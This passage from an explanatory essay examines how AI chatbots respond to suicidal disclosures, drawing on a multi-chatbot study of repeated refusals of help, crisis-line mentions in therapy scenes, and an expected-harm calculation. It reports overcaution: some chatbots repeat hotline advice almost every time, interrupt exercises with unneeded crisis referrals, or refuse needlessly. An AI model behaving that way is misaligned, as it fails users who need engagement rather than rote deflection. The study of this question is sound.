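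The standard crisis response could also be improved for the people who need it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then refused outside help up to ten times. The chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations. After that, some chatbots repeated the advice and others dropped it.

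| Chatbot | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% |

Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of the replies urging outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from getting it. That question could help someone in danger, and someone wrongly flagged as at risk would probably find it less annoying than another hotline number. But nobody has tested which kind of reply makes people more likely to seek help. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safeguards that consumer apps may add.

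A single response can't suit every situation. Reassurance may comfort a frightened user, but the therapy scenes show that it can disrupt an exercise that requires staying with the fear. A novelist who wants a convincing suicidal narrator and a person planning suicide need different replies to some of the same questions.

### Could an assistant adapt to each user?

An assistant that recognizes these differences could protect one person without restricting another. Some models already do this better than others. Of the 274 flagged mentions of crisis lines or emergency services in the therapy scenes, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. GPT-6 Astra improved on both safety and needless refusals, which suggests that making a model safer doesn't always lead to more needless refusals.

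The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested adapted only partly to how serious the user's disclosure was. After the user changed the subject, the chatbots brought up outside help again in 68% of conversations where the user had said they intended to act, compared with 40% where the user had only a passive wish to be dead. But how long a chatbot kept recommending help after refusals depended much more on the chatbot than on how serious the danger was.

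Knowing a relevant fact doesn't guarantee a good response either. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) compared chatbots with and without an instruction about the user's age. When the teenager in the conversation kept pressing, failures involving mental health diagnoses rose by 11.8 percentage points without the instruction and 9.9 points with it. Common Sense Media concludes from its tests of Claude that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere.

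Adaptation also can't separate people whose messages look the same. Suppose a share $p$ of them would lose 200 points from a response and the rest would gain one. The average favors avoiding that response when

$$200p > 1-p,$$

which means when $p$ is above about 0.5%. If 0.2% of all users are vulnerable, a hint only about 2.5 times as common among them is enough to reach that threshold. Above it, someone who cares only about the average and someone who puts the worst-off first would both choose the safer response.

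Maximizing the average and putting the worst-off first would lead to different choices much more often if few vulnerable users came to harm. If the riskier response left only one in 100 vulnerable users 200 points worse off and everyone else one point better off, the safer response would have the higher average only if at least about half the people sending such messages were vulnerable. A rule that put the worst-off first would favor the safer response even if almost none of them were.
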